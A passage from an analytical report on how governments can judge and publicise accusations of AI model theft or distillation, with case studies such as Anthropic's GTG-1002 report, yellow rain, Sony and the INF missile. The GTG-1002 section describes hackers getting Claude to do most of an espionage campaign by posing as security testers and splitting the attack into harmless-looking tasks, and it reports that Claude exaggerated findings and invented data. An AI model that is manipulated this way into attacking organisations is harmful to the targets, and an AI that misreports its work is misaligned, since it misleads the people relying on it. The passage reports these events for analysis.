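Most threat intelligence firms are in North America, but Chinese organisations also publish accusations. In September 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. Part of their evidence was that the hackers kept American office hours and stopped for American holidays. American prosecutors had used the same kind of evidence, which is easy to fake, against Chinese army officers. In 2024 the Chinese centre claimed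 that American agencies had made up the story of Volt Typhoon, which the United States describes as a group of Chinese state hackers inside American infrastructure.

Chinese reports deserve the same tests as American ones. Even a true accusation against the United States may not show a breach, because it has never promised to give up political or military spying. But if one country accused another of stealing a model, the accused country could publish a report making a similar accusation, and people in other countries might believe neither.

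A firm's nationality is a poor guide to whether a particular finding is true. Kaspersky, a Russian company, exposed the forged clue in Olympic Destroyer, the malware used in an attack that American officials blamed on Russia. Others could check its finding by examining the same malware.

### GTG-1002

In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic used its own records to accuse a state of espionage. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude against other organisations. They didn't steal the model. According to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, Anthropic's Logan Graham told Congress that they had neither hacked the company nor compromised the model's internal code.

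Anthropic called the hackers GTG-1002 and described them as a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. They told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the hackers had to check its work.

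Many security specialists were unconvinced. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some critics called the report "made up" and others thought the company had overstated the incident. Anthropic had published no indicators, so nobody could search their own network for signs of the group. A day later, it also corrected its announcement of the report, which had claimed that Claude made thousands of requests per second. The correct figure was thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

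The announcement expressed "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, while the full report stated this as fact. Neither gave reasons for the attribution. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese state hackers, and its targets fitted the aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he couldn't reveal all the evidence, but Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories.

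The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence, but the public can't judge how much overlapped. The working hours add little.

Klein also said that people had built the software that coordinated the attack, and that this was the hardest part. The 80–90% figure therefore depends on what counts as work. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but complained that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated.

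Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found the choice of Claude odd. Chinese spies could have used a private model that no American company was watching, so she suspected that they wanted to be seen, perhaps to send Washington a message. Someone who wanted to frame China might have made the same choice. But the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 report also relied heavily on Claude, so state hackers may think a good model is worth the risk of exposure.

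### Repetition is not confirmation

Anthropic's account spread quickly. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) repeated Anthropic's "high confidence" when the committee called witnesses to a hearing. Senators Hassan and Ernst cited Anthropic's report in a letter urging the White House's cyber director to work with Congress on the threat. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, describes the group more cautiously as "likely China nexus" but cites Anthropic's report for every technique it lists.

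The story also changed as people retold it. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* refers to about 30 "US targets", although Anthropic had described the targets as global.

None of this is independent confirmation. If A's analysts treated the two congressional letters and the catalogue entry as three more sources, they would count Anthropic's evidence four times. No victim, government or other security firm appears to have publicly confirmed the campaign from its own records. Anthropic later called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is weaker than its original wording.

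The lack of public confirmation is only weak evidence against the account, because victims often avoid publicity. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and the authorities, and some of them may have found matching evidence and kept it private.

### Victim, witness and competitor

In the dispute over distillation, American AI developers are the alleged victims, hold most of the evidence and compete with the companies they accuse. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google complained in February 2026 about attempts to copy their models. OpenAI sent its complaint to a congressional committee, and Anthropic called for industry and policymakers to act quickly.

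The three companies keep separate records, so their complaints support one another to some extent. But OpenAI and Anthropic would both benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between companies with opposing interests would be. Computer Weekly noted that AI developers are themselves accused of taking other people's work, and that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. That makes the developers less sympathetic victims, but it does not affect whether their query records are accurate.

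Anthropic had mixed interests in the GTG-1002 case. Admitting that hackers had misused Claude was embarrassing, but the report also advertised how much Claude could do and ended by urging security teams to use AI, which Anthropic sells, for defence.

### Grading a report

A's analysts could ask five questions about each important claim in a company's report:

1. What raw indicators can outsiders check for themselves?
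2. How confident is the company, and does it explain why?
3. Which other explanations did it consider, and why did it reject them?
4. Has anyone confirmed the claim from separate evidence?
5. What does the company gain if people believe it?

They should grade each claim separately, because a company may have excellent evidence of a break-in but poor evidence of who ordered it. The results below come from applying the questions to the claim that a state was responsible.

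| Question | Mandiant on APT1 | Anthropic on GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw indicators | Strong: more than 3,000 published | Weak: none published, some shared privately |
| Stated confidence | Fair: detailed reasons, but the wording ranges from "likely" to "little doubt" | Weak: "high confidence", with reasons given only later and in part |
| Other explanations | Fair: considers one and calls it unlikely | Weak: discusses none |
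| Independent confirmation | Fairly strong | None in public |
| Interest in the outcome | Sells security services | Sells AI for defence and competes with Chinese developers |

Several others besides Mandiant had tracked the group in its report. The Council on Foreign Relations' *PLA Unit 61398* lists other names for the group, such as Comment Panda, which follows the security firm CrowdStrike's naming system. The 2014 US charges also placed the five accused officers in Unit 61398 and identified one of them, Wang Dong, as UglyGorilla. This confirmation is good but imperfect, because the prosecutors may have drawn on Mandiant's work and no court has tested the charges at trial.

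A could therefore rely heavily on the claim that the group worked from Shanghai, and nearly as heavily on the link to Unit 61398. It would need other evidence to say that Party leaders had directed the hacking.

In the GTG-1002 case, A could reasonably accept that somebody had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, because Anthropic saw that activity directly and inventing it would have been very risky. But A should treat the claim about the Chinese state as a lead for its own agencies. Those agencies could ask Anthropic for the private indicators and compare them with their own intercepts. A good match would quickly raise the grade.

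The last question should affect how closely readers check a claim, not whether they dismiss it, since a company with something to sell may still be right. Some claims go against the company's interest. Anthropic, for example, had little to gain from reporting that Claude made things up during the attack, so that detail is easier to believe than those that flatter the company.

AI developers can publish reports that are easier to check. In its September 2026 account of the Russian group, Anthropic named the malware, included a section for indicators of compromise and noted that Microsoft had described the same way of infecting hotel Wi-Fi users in July. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's description of the method, though not necessarily the attribution to Russia. Anthropic also warned that it had chosen its most notable and novel cases, so A shouldn't use them to estimate how common such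 attacks are or whether they are increasing.

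## Combining the evidence into a compliance judgement

By this stage, country A's government may have the developer's logs, a match between the two models, a security firm's report and perhaps an intercepted message. Any of these could be wrong. A's analysts have to judge the findings together, and should first ask what else could have produced them.

### Other explanations for the same evidence

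| Explanation | What would count against it | Would B have broken a promise like that of 2015? |
|---|---|---|
| B's company developed its model independently | Planted facts, traces of the secret training order, matching units | No |
| B's company distilled the model | Planted facts that no customer ever saw | Doubtful, even if B's government backed it |
| Criminals stole the weights and resold them | Intruders who used a state's private tools | Only if officials knowingly supported the theft |
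| An insider acted alone | Money or instructions from B before the copying | No |
| A third state took the weights | Intercepts that tie the thieves to B | Only if B knowingly supported the theft |

Tests on the model can rule out independent development and distillation, but not the other three explanations. Two explanations can be true at once. For example, an insider might sell the weights to a criminal, who then sells them to a ministry.

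Analysts should write down what each explanation predicts before more evidence arrives. Otherwise they may adjust their favourite explanation to fit whatever turns up.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose 2% of the AI services on sale in B derive from stolen weights, and A has a test that flags 90% of copies and 1% of innocent services. If A tested 10,000 services, it would flag 180 of the 200 copies and 98 of the 9,800 innocent ones. The chance that a flagged service is a copy is 180 in 278, or about 65%.

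The same sum is easier to extend in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The odds start at 2 to 98. The test flags copies 90 times as often as innocent services, so its likelihood ratio is 90. The new odds are (2/98) × 90, or about 1.84 to 1, which is again a probability of 65%.

Now suppose A gets records from the company that rented out the thief's server. The records show a file of the right size going from that server to the network of B's company. A's analysts think such records are ten times more likely to exist if B's company has the weights than if it doesn't. The odds that it has them rise to 18.4 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

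The 95% is only the probability that the service derives from stolen weights. If states directed 60% of such thefts, the probability that B's government directed the theft is 0.95 × 0.6, or about 57%, which American analysts could still call "likely".

Better evidence about the model would barely raise the probability that the charge is true, which can't exceed 60% until A learns more about who ordered the theft. To reach 90%, A would need evidence, such as an intercept, that was about twelve times more likely if B's government had directed the theft than if it hadn't.

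The starting figure of 2% also matters, and nobody knows the true one.

| Services that are copies | After the match | After the server records | Charge against the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 31% | 82% | 49% |
| 2% | 65% | 95% | 57% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% | 59% |

A's analysts should show their minister the whole table. A single figure would look more certain than it is.

The example also treats all innocent services alike, although those running distilled models are more likely to match. Suppose 10% of services run distilled models and the test flags a fifth of those. The probability that a matching service uses stolen weights is then only 38%, or 86% once the server records are included. The probability that the charge against the state is true falls from its earlier value to 52%.

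### Two findings from one source

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the findings are independent, given each explanation. Suppose instead that B's company uses its model only internally, and a single informant gives A both the model's replies and the server records. He might have invented the whole story to earn a reward. He could have put the questions to A's own model, which would give perfectly matching replies, and typed up the records himself.

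If every false match came from a forger like this, and forgers supplied the records as often as honest informants do, the records would leave the probability of a copy (A) at 65% and that of the charge against the state at 39%. If half the false matches came from forgers, the records would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 instead of 10, which would raise the probabilities to 77% and 46%.

Analysts can make the same mistake even when nobody has forged evidence, for example if one security firm supplies both the tip about which company to test and the forensic report that seems to confirm the tip.

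### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, Reagan's secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies in Laos and Cambodia, and of using them in Afghanistan. He said the United States had physical evidence. The history of the charge, which Tucker (2001) traces in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, shows how findings that look independent can share the same weakness.

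Refugees from Laos, mostly Hmong whose army the CIA had once supported, described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that fell like rain. They said people then bled, vomited and died. A laboratory in Minnesota found poisons called trichothecenes on leaves from Cambodia, and a second laboratory found them in powder from Laos. In February 1982 the American intelligence agencies admitted that their evidence of a Soviet role was not "proof in the scientific sense", but called the case "thoroughly convincing".

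By then, a British government scientist had looked at the yellow spots under a microscope and found that they were mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviet Union had added pollen to carry the poison into the lungs. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, doubted this and consulted other scientists, one of whom said the spots sounded like bee droppings. The pollen grains were hollow, as if bees had digested them. Even neighbouring spots on the same leaf held different kinds of pollen, which is hard to explain if a factory had mixed the material. In 1984 Meselson and two colleagues watched bees in Thailand release a shower of droppings over an acre or more.

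Other laboratories did not confirm the positive results either. An American army laboratory found no trichothecenes in more than 80 samples. British scientists found none in about 70, even when they tested parts of samples that had been positive in Minnesota. Defenders of the charge replied that the poisons could have broken down in storage, and a US Navy researcher found that they disappear from leaves within a week. But the Minnesota laboratory had published only a small fraction of its results from more than 250 control samples, so outsiders couldn't tell how often it found poison where there was none.

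There were hundreds of refugee accounts, but nearly all of those from Laos came from two camps run by former Hmong army officers. Hmong leaders chose whom the Americans interviewed, and many refugees hoped that cooperating would get them asylum. When American officials questioned some of the same people again, the officials found little or no confirmation of the earlier accounts.

The officials also pointed out that reported attacks fell sharply in 1983, and credited American pressure. Meselson's group answered that reports would also have fallen if there had never been any attacks and interviewers had stopped accepting the stories uncritically. If both explanations predict the decline about equally well, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the decline doesn't help us choose between them.

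Some evidence still favours the government. The reports matched intelligence about military operations surprisingly well, and the mixtures of poisons were unusual for the tropics. Tucker thinks some other chemical agent may have been involved and considers the matter unsolved. When he wrote, the United States had not retracted its charge about Laos and Cambodia, although Robert Gates had told the Senate in 1991 that the CIA's allegation about Afghanistan was false.

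No checklist of possible explanations for yellow rain drawn up in 1981 would have included bees. A's analysts should therefore leave some probability for an explanation nobody has thought of, and show their evidence to outside scientists before a minister speaks publicly about it.

### Grading the finding

Reagan's January 1984 report to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984) graded seven Soviet activities. It said the Soviet Union had "almost certainly" broken the missile defence treaty with its Krasnoyarsk radar, had "probably" broken two limits in SALT II, and was "likely" to have exceeded the limit on nuclear tests. It said without qualification that the Soviets had "repeatedly violated" their obligations on chemical and biological weapons.

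These grades have a mixed record. Reagan (1987), *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, raised the radar's grade to "a clear violation", and the Soviet foreign minister later used the same words about it. The United States withdrew the charge about nuclear tests. The finding on chemical and biological weapons gave a single grade to the weak charge about yellow rain and the strong one about the Soviet biological weapons programme, which defectors later confirmed was enormous. The Congressional Research Service's *Yellow Rain and Related Issues* did separate whether anyone had used such weapons from whether the Soviet Union was implicated.

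The current system has fewer grades. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) uses "violation" when the United States has determined that a state broke a binding agreement, and "compliance concern" when it has reason to suspect this but legal or factual doubts remain. For promises that aren't legally binding, the terms are "non-adherence" and "adherence concern". These terms would probably apply to a breach of the 2015 promise on commercial hacking, because it was a statement by two leaders, not a treaty.

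The State Department's findings on biological weapons show the difference. The department judged that Russia and North Korea were violating the ban, because it assessed that both had offensive programmes. It recorded only a concern about Iran, because American officials struggled to tell some of Iran's permitted medical research from prohibited work. It also recorded a concern about China's research on toxins, and said it didn't have enough information to decide whether China had destroyed an older weapons programme.

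Critics have attacked these reports from opposite sides. Spring and Dodge (2012), in *Annual Compliance Report*, called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity", while the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* complained that a later one offered little evidence. Both have a point. Readers can't tell whether a "concern" means a 20% chance of a violation or a 70% chance.

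The same word also covers two kinds of doubt. If A had proof that B's government ran a distillation campaign, it would still be unclear whether the promise prohibited distillation. With stolen weights, the promise would probably be clear, but the facts would be in doubt. A should say which kind of doubt it means, because more intelligence can resolve only doubt about the facts.

A compliance judgement should also include an assessment of how much the theft matters. Hafemeister's *Net Benefit Analysis of US/Soviet Arms Control* quotes a Senate condition that required the president to list violations and probable violations and compare their military significance. A probable theft of the best model in the world may deserve more attention than a confirmed theft of an obsolete one.

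A compliance judgement can become more severe without the public learning why. In April 2025 the State Department said only that it remained concerned about China's adherence to its nuclear test moratorium. In February 2026 two of its senior officials said that China had carried out a secret test, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The organisation that monitors nuclear tests had recorded two tiny tremors in June 2020, but said it couldn't determine their cause from that data alone. China called the allegations "outright lies", according to Space War. The officials may have had secret evidence, but outsiders couldn't judge whether it justified the change.

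### Asking before accusing

A government can raise a concern privately with the other side. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body in Geneva that dealt with questions about their agreements on missiles and missile defences. According to the 1984 report, American officials raised their concerns there and through diplomatic messages before publishing them. The Soviet Union also asked for a special session of the commission in 1986, after Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing SALT II.

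Private questions let a state correct itself without a public confession. Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, notes that Moscow fixed some early problems under the INF Treaty after American diplomats raised them, but never admitted breaking the rules. But a state that wants to keep cheating can deny the violation. The United States asked Russia about a banned cruise missile in May 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014. Russia denied the charge and went on to deploy several battalions of the missile.

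Consultation can't make up for weak evidence either. The Carter administration protested privately about chemical attacks in 1979, two years before Haig's speech. Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union rejected the protests, and the exchange did not strengthen the American evidence.

In the invented case, A could ask B for the training records of the company's model, including the dates, the computers used and some early saved versions. An innocent company should have these records but might reasonably refuse to show them to a competitor's government, so the two states would do better to agree in advance on a neutral laboratory to examine them. Faking months of consistent records would be hard, though perhaps not for a company with a ministry's help.

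Asking also warns a guilty company, which might withdraw the model or retrain it. A should therefore save the product's replies and any published weights before asking. If naming only one company would reveal that A has a source there, A should ask about several.

### How sure A needs to be

Let *p* be the probability that B is guilty, *F* the harm from accusing an innocent state, and *M* the harm from failing to accuse a guilty one. Accusing B does an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*, and staying silent an expected harm of *pM*. A should accuse B when

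*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

A false accusation could destroy a pledge that B was keeping, punish an innocent company, make A's next accusation harder to believe, and leave the real thief with the model. If A misses a theft, B keeps its advantage and learns that it can steal again. But the harm from a missed theft, *M*, shrinks as the stolen model becomes outdated, so A needs to be more certain to accuse B ten months after a suspected theft than one month after.

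*F* and *M* depend on what A plans to do. These figures are again invented.

| Step | *F* | *M* | Needed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask B privately | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Express concern in public | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Declare a breach | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Impose sanctions | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The 57% from the worked example is high enough to justify asking privately or expressing concern publicly, but not declaring a breach. If one informant had supplied both findings and the figure were 46%, A should only ask privately.

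Tucker suggests a similar scale. He would accept the civil courts' standard (more likely true than not) for expressing concern, and something close to the criminal standard for persuading other governments to impose sanctions. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan official, defended the yellow rain charge by arguing that "the world is not a courtroom" and that waiting for scientific proof would have cost lives. This is a good argument for speaking early about ongoing attacks, but it is weaker when a model has already been stolen, unless B is likely to steal another one soon.

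Tucker also distinguishes doubt that remains after careful work from doubt caused by careless work. If A's figure is only 57% because nobody sent the samples to a second laboratory, A should send them before doing anything else.

A's elected leaders should set the threshold, not the analysts who estimate *p*, because weighing a damaged relationship against a stolen model is a political choice. The developer shouldn't set it either, since it suffers from the theft but bears little of the harm from a false accusation. The leaders should set the threshold before they know who the suspect is, then apply it equally to friends and rivals.

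Leaders with a stake in the answer may still pressure their analysts. Tucker says that officials with a strong political interest in the outcome directed the yellow rain investigation. American law now provides some protection. The State Department needs the agreement of the director of national intelligence for its annual report, and the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title also has the director send Congress a separate assessment. A's parliament could ask for a separate assessment too, with a secret annex giving the probability, the main rival explanations and any shared sources.

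## Making the accusation without exposing sources

Suppose A's leaders decide the evidence is strong enough to accuse B. Their best evidence may be an intercepted message in which one of B's intelligence officers arranges to hand the weights to the company. Publishing the message would convince many doubters, but it would also show B which account A was reading, and B would stop using it. If A publishes only its conclusion, it keeps the source, but everyone else has to take its word.

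Staying silent also has a drawback, because B has no reason to fear a source that A never acts on. As a rough illustration, suppose A catches 60% of B's thefts with the source and would catch 20% without it. If B attempts five more thefts, losing the source means A misses two more of them on average. If publication has a 50% chance of exposing the source, the expected loss is one more missed theft. A should publish only if the accusation's benefit outweighs that loss, for example by bringing other countries into sanctions that make B stop.

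### The disclosure dilemma

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that governments often want to reveal intelligence about other states' violations but hold back because disclosure would also reveal how they got it. It proposes that governments give the intelligence to an international organisation that can analyse and act on it without spreading it widely.

Carnegie and Carson compiled data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

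A tip can stay secret because inspectors need it only to decide where to look. In 1993 the United States let the IAEA's board see satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea at a closed meeting, and the agency then demanded access to the sites. An organisation that handled model theft could work similarly. The accuser would tell it which company to test, and it would publish the test results but not the tip.

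The fall in undeclared facilities may have had other causes, since the IAEA also gained wider inspection powers in the 1990s. Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that the arrangement gives the states that supply intelligence some hidden influence and fits badly with the openness people expect of international organisations. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also thinks sharing intelligence creates risks for both the intelligence services and the inspectors, but considers it critical to verifying arms control.

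Publicity can also damage the rule that A is trying to defend. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing violations shows other states that cheating is more common than they knew and makes the cheaters look more threatening. If A announced six thefts in one year, some governments might conclude that everyone steals models and that they should too. Carnegie and Carson argue that governments aware of this danger expose violations selectively.

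### Deciding whether to go public

Egloff and Smeets's *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* offers a framework for this decision. A government should first know what it wants from an accusation. It might want to establish a norm, deter or stop the culprit, make the culprit spend time replacing its tools, help potential victims defend themselves, build a coalition, or show that its own agencies are competent.

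These goals need different amounts of proof. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which found that public exposure made the groups pause but did not deter them. If A only wants B's hackers to abandon their servers, it can publish the servers' addresses without proving who used them. To win support for sanctions, it needs evidence against B's government.

Egloff and Smeets then group the considerations that help or hinder an accusation under four headings:

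- **Intelligence:** how sure the government is, what it would lose or gain by publishing, what tools the culprit would have to replace, and whether the story may leak anyway
- **Severity:** what the operation did, what its authors intended, and whether the accuser does the same things itself
- **Politics:** relations with the culprit, and the timing of summits and negotiations
- **Follow-up:** what the government will do next, who else is watching, and which allies will join in

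Publishing can sometimes improve a government's intelligence. A could watch how B's hackers clean up after an unexpected disclosure, or reveal those of B's methods it finds hardest to detect, hoping that B will switch to ones it can detect more easily. That requires great confidence in its other sources.

Egloff and Smeets apply the framework to four Russian military intelligence officers whom Dutch agents caught in April 2018. The officers had parked near the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The Dutch expelled them and, in October, published their passports, photographs of the equipment and a receipt for a taxi from their barracks to the airport. This revealed very little about Dutch intelligence, because the Russians already knew that the officers had been caught. Egloff and Smeets point out that publishing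 similar evidence would have been much harder if the Dutch had got it by breaking into Russian computers.

The Dutch also spent the six months preparing other governments. Within a day of the announcement, seventeen other states and two international organisations had made or supported similar accusations. A thief who copies weights from another continent won't leave a car full of equipment behind, so A will rarely have evidence that is this convincing and that it can publish with so little risk to its sources.

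### From a private protest to an indictment

A private protest reveals the least, but B still learns from it that A knows something, and precise questions can point to the source. In April 2026 the State Department sent Beijing a demarche (a formal diplomatic protest) about distillation, according to Reuters, as cited in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026). Other American embassies were to raise the issue with their host governments.

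Warning the developer reveals a little more. If A's spies learn which password the thief is using, A can tell the developer to change it. B will notice that the password has stopped working but may assume this was routine maintenance. A vaguer warning to watch for unusual transfers protects the source better, but the developer may not know how to act on it.

Sharing evidence with allies lets them compare the claim with their own intelligence. The Dutch were watching for the Russian officers because British intelligence had warned them. But every extra reader increases the chance of a leak, and allies may have their own interests. Egloff and Smeets note that one agency may be quietly following a hacking group to collect information while an allied agency publicly denounces the group.

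A can also let a security firm publish first and then publicly agree. The firm's report reveals only what the firm could see, but A can't control when the firm publishes or what it says. If A secretly gave the firm its main evidence, A's endorsement isn't independent confirmation, and both will look dishonest if the arrangement comes out.

A can publish B's addresses, malware and methods in a technical advisory under its own name so that others can defend themselves. Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA), explained that network administrators fix a weakness sooner when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using it. But B also learns from the advisory which of its tools A can recognise. An advisory may leave out the evidence about who gave the orders, as the agencies' September advisory on distillation, AA26-251A, apparently did.

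A detailed indictment usually reveals the most. Prosecutors may have to prove their case in court, so they build it from evidence they are willing to show, such as emails obtained with a search warrant. B learns a lot about the investigation, but it already knows that American companies hand over emails when a judge orders them to. A can therefore publish hundreds of pages without exposing a spy, provided the thief used services in countries that will cooperate.

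Governments differ in how readily they accuse one another in public. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* compares 164 official accusations by four countries. The United States made 109, Germany 32, Australia 17 and Japan 6.

### Sony

In November 2014 hackers destroyed data on thousands of computers at Sony Pictures and published employees' salaries and private emails. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. Less than a month later, the FBI blamed the North Korean government.

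The FBI's *Update in Sony Investigation* gave three grounds for blaming North Korea. The malware resembled earlier North Korean malware, including in specific lines of code. Internet addresses written into the malware had communicated with addresses that North Korea was known to use. The tools also resembled those used in an attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters the year before. The FBI said it couldn't share everything because it had to protect sensitive sources and methods.

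Many security specialists were not persuaded. Schneier (2015), in *Attack Attribution in Cyberspace*, called the evidence "circumstantial and not very convincing" and noted that the hackers hadn't mentioned the film until the press did. He thought the culprits were more likely hackers with a grudge against Sony, or perhaps an angry insider. John Dickson, a former air force intelligence officer, doubted that North Korea could have carried out the attack without help, according to *Doubts remain on North Korea role in Sony attack* (2014). Others found the public evidence sufficient. Dmitri Alperovitch of CrowdStrike told Business Insider, in *Stop Saying North Korea Didn't Hack Sony*, that the malware and servers linked the attack to a group his firm had traced back to 2006.

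Schneier accepted that the government probably had secret evidence as well. He wrote that the NSA might even have evidence that Kim approved the plan, but that he could have said much the same about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion, when the government turned out to be wrong.

In January the FBI's director, James Comey, added that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their location and had connected directly from addresses that only North Koreans used. Sceptics replied that other hackers could have faked this, and Comey said there was further evidence he couldn't discuss.

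Later that month, the New York Times reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. The Department of Defense later released a copy of the article in an email, *NY Times piece on Sony* (2015). According to former officials and outside experts, the NSA had entered through Chinese networks and connections in Malaysia, with help from South Korea and other allies. It had planted software that could follow the work of many of the North's hackers, and the evidence this software gathered was critical in persuading Barack Obama to accuse North Korea.

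Goldsmith (2015), in *Reactions to NYT Story on North Korean Cyber Penetration*, observed that the article contained no more actual evidence of North Korean responsibility than the FBI's statements did. But he expected it to settle the question, because it described how the government knew and because a newspaper had vouched for the account. He also expected that description to help North Korea by making the NSA's methods less effective, probably by a lot.

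The NSA's access did not prevent the attack on Sony. Officials said the agency should have been able to see the first malicious emails in September, but the emails didn't look unusual, and investigators understood them only after the attack. A source inside B's networks might likewise help A identify a thief afterward but not let A warn the developer in time.

In September 2018 the Justice Department published a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who allegedly worked for a North Korean front company. The complaint was 172 pages long and unusually detailed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department announces charges against North Korean in 2014 Sony hack* (2018). It describes about 100 search warrants for roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and about 85 formal requests to other countries (copy held at the National Security Archive). Investigators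 linked the cyberattacks through shared accounts, malware and internet addresses, according to the Justice Department's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks*.

This gave outsiders far more to examine than the FBI gave them in 2014, and most of the evidence it described came from legal process. But it took almost four years to appear, and a stolen model would be obsolete by then.

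### The missile without a name

In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range, between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It didn't name the missile or say when Russia had tested it, so outside experts had to guess which missile it meant. Russia denied the charge and complained that the Americans had provided no real evidence.

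American officials told Russia more in private. By 2017 the State Department's compliance report said that they had given Moscow the names of the companies that made the missile and its launcher, the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis, and the coordinates of the tests. Russia already had these details by then, but publishing them would have shown other countries what the United States could observe.

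Christopher Ford, then on the National Security Council staff, publicly disclosed the missile's name, 9M729, at an event in Washington in November 2017, more than three years after the accusation. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was within the limit.

A year later, Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia had tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test might have looked legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

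That explanation would have been very useful to other governments in 2014, but it would also have revealed to Russia that American sensors could recognise the same missile in both kinds of test. Coats said that Russia had completed its test programme by 2015, so giving the explanation in 2018 probably did less harm to the United States than it would have in 2014.

The Dutch government told its parliament in November 2018 that its own intelligence confirmed that the missile existed. In December, NATO's foreign ministers jointly declared that Russia was violating the treaty. Washington had persuaded its allies, but Russia had already deployed the missile, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

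Washington kept details from the public after giving them to Russia. Once A has told B privately which product it suspects, A could instead name the product publicly. This would give B no further warning, and outsiders could then run their own tests on the product.

### "We have information"

The White House faced a similar choice in 2026, when it accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. In an April 23 memo to the heads of federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China" for deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He promised to share information with American developers and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable.

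The memo's description of the campaigns, as Uren quotes it, gives no account names, technical traces or other evidence that an outsider could check. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already complained publicly about distillation in February, and Anthropic had published figures, so Kratsios could make the general accusation without revealing a government source. Uren accepted the accusation but criticised the response because the memo didn't mention tighter chip export controls. In *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that separating unauthorised distillation from ordinary use would be like looking for needles in a haystack.

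China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to Uren, and the Foreign Ministry said it smeared the achievements of China's AI industry. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* slightly strengthened the accusation in repeating it. It says the administration accused "China-backed actors", but the quoted words of the memo mention only where the entities were based. Under a pledge like the 2015 one, A would have to prove that the state backed them.

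In July Kratsios made a much more specific claim. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes his post on X, which said "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop the Kimi K3 model. He said Moonshot had built a sophisticated internal platform for switching between methods of access to avoid detection. He also said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand.

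He didn't say where the information came from, and the post offered nothing that outsiders could test. Shen reported that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence. An anonymous AI commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally by April or May, before it could have distilled Fable, and said he would wait for the government's evidence. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) found no official comment yet from Moonshot, Anthropic or the Chinese embassy.

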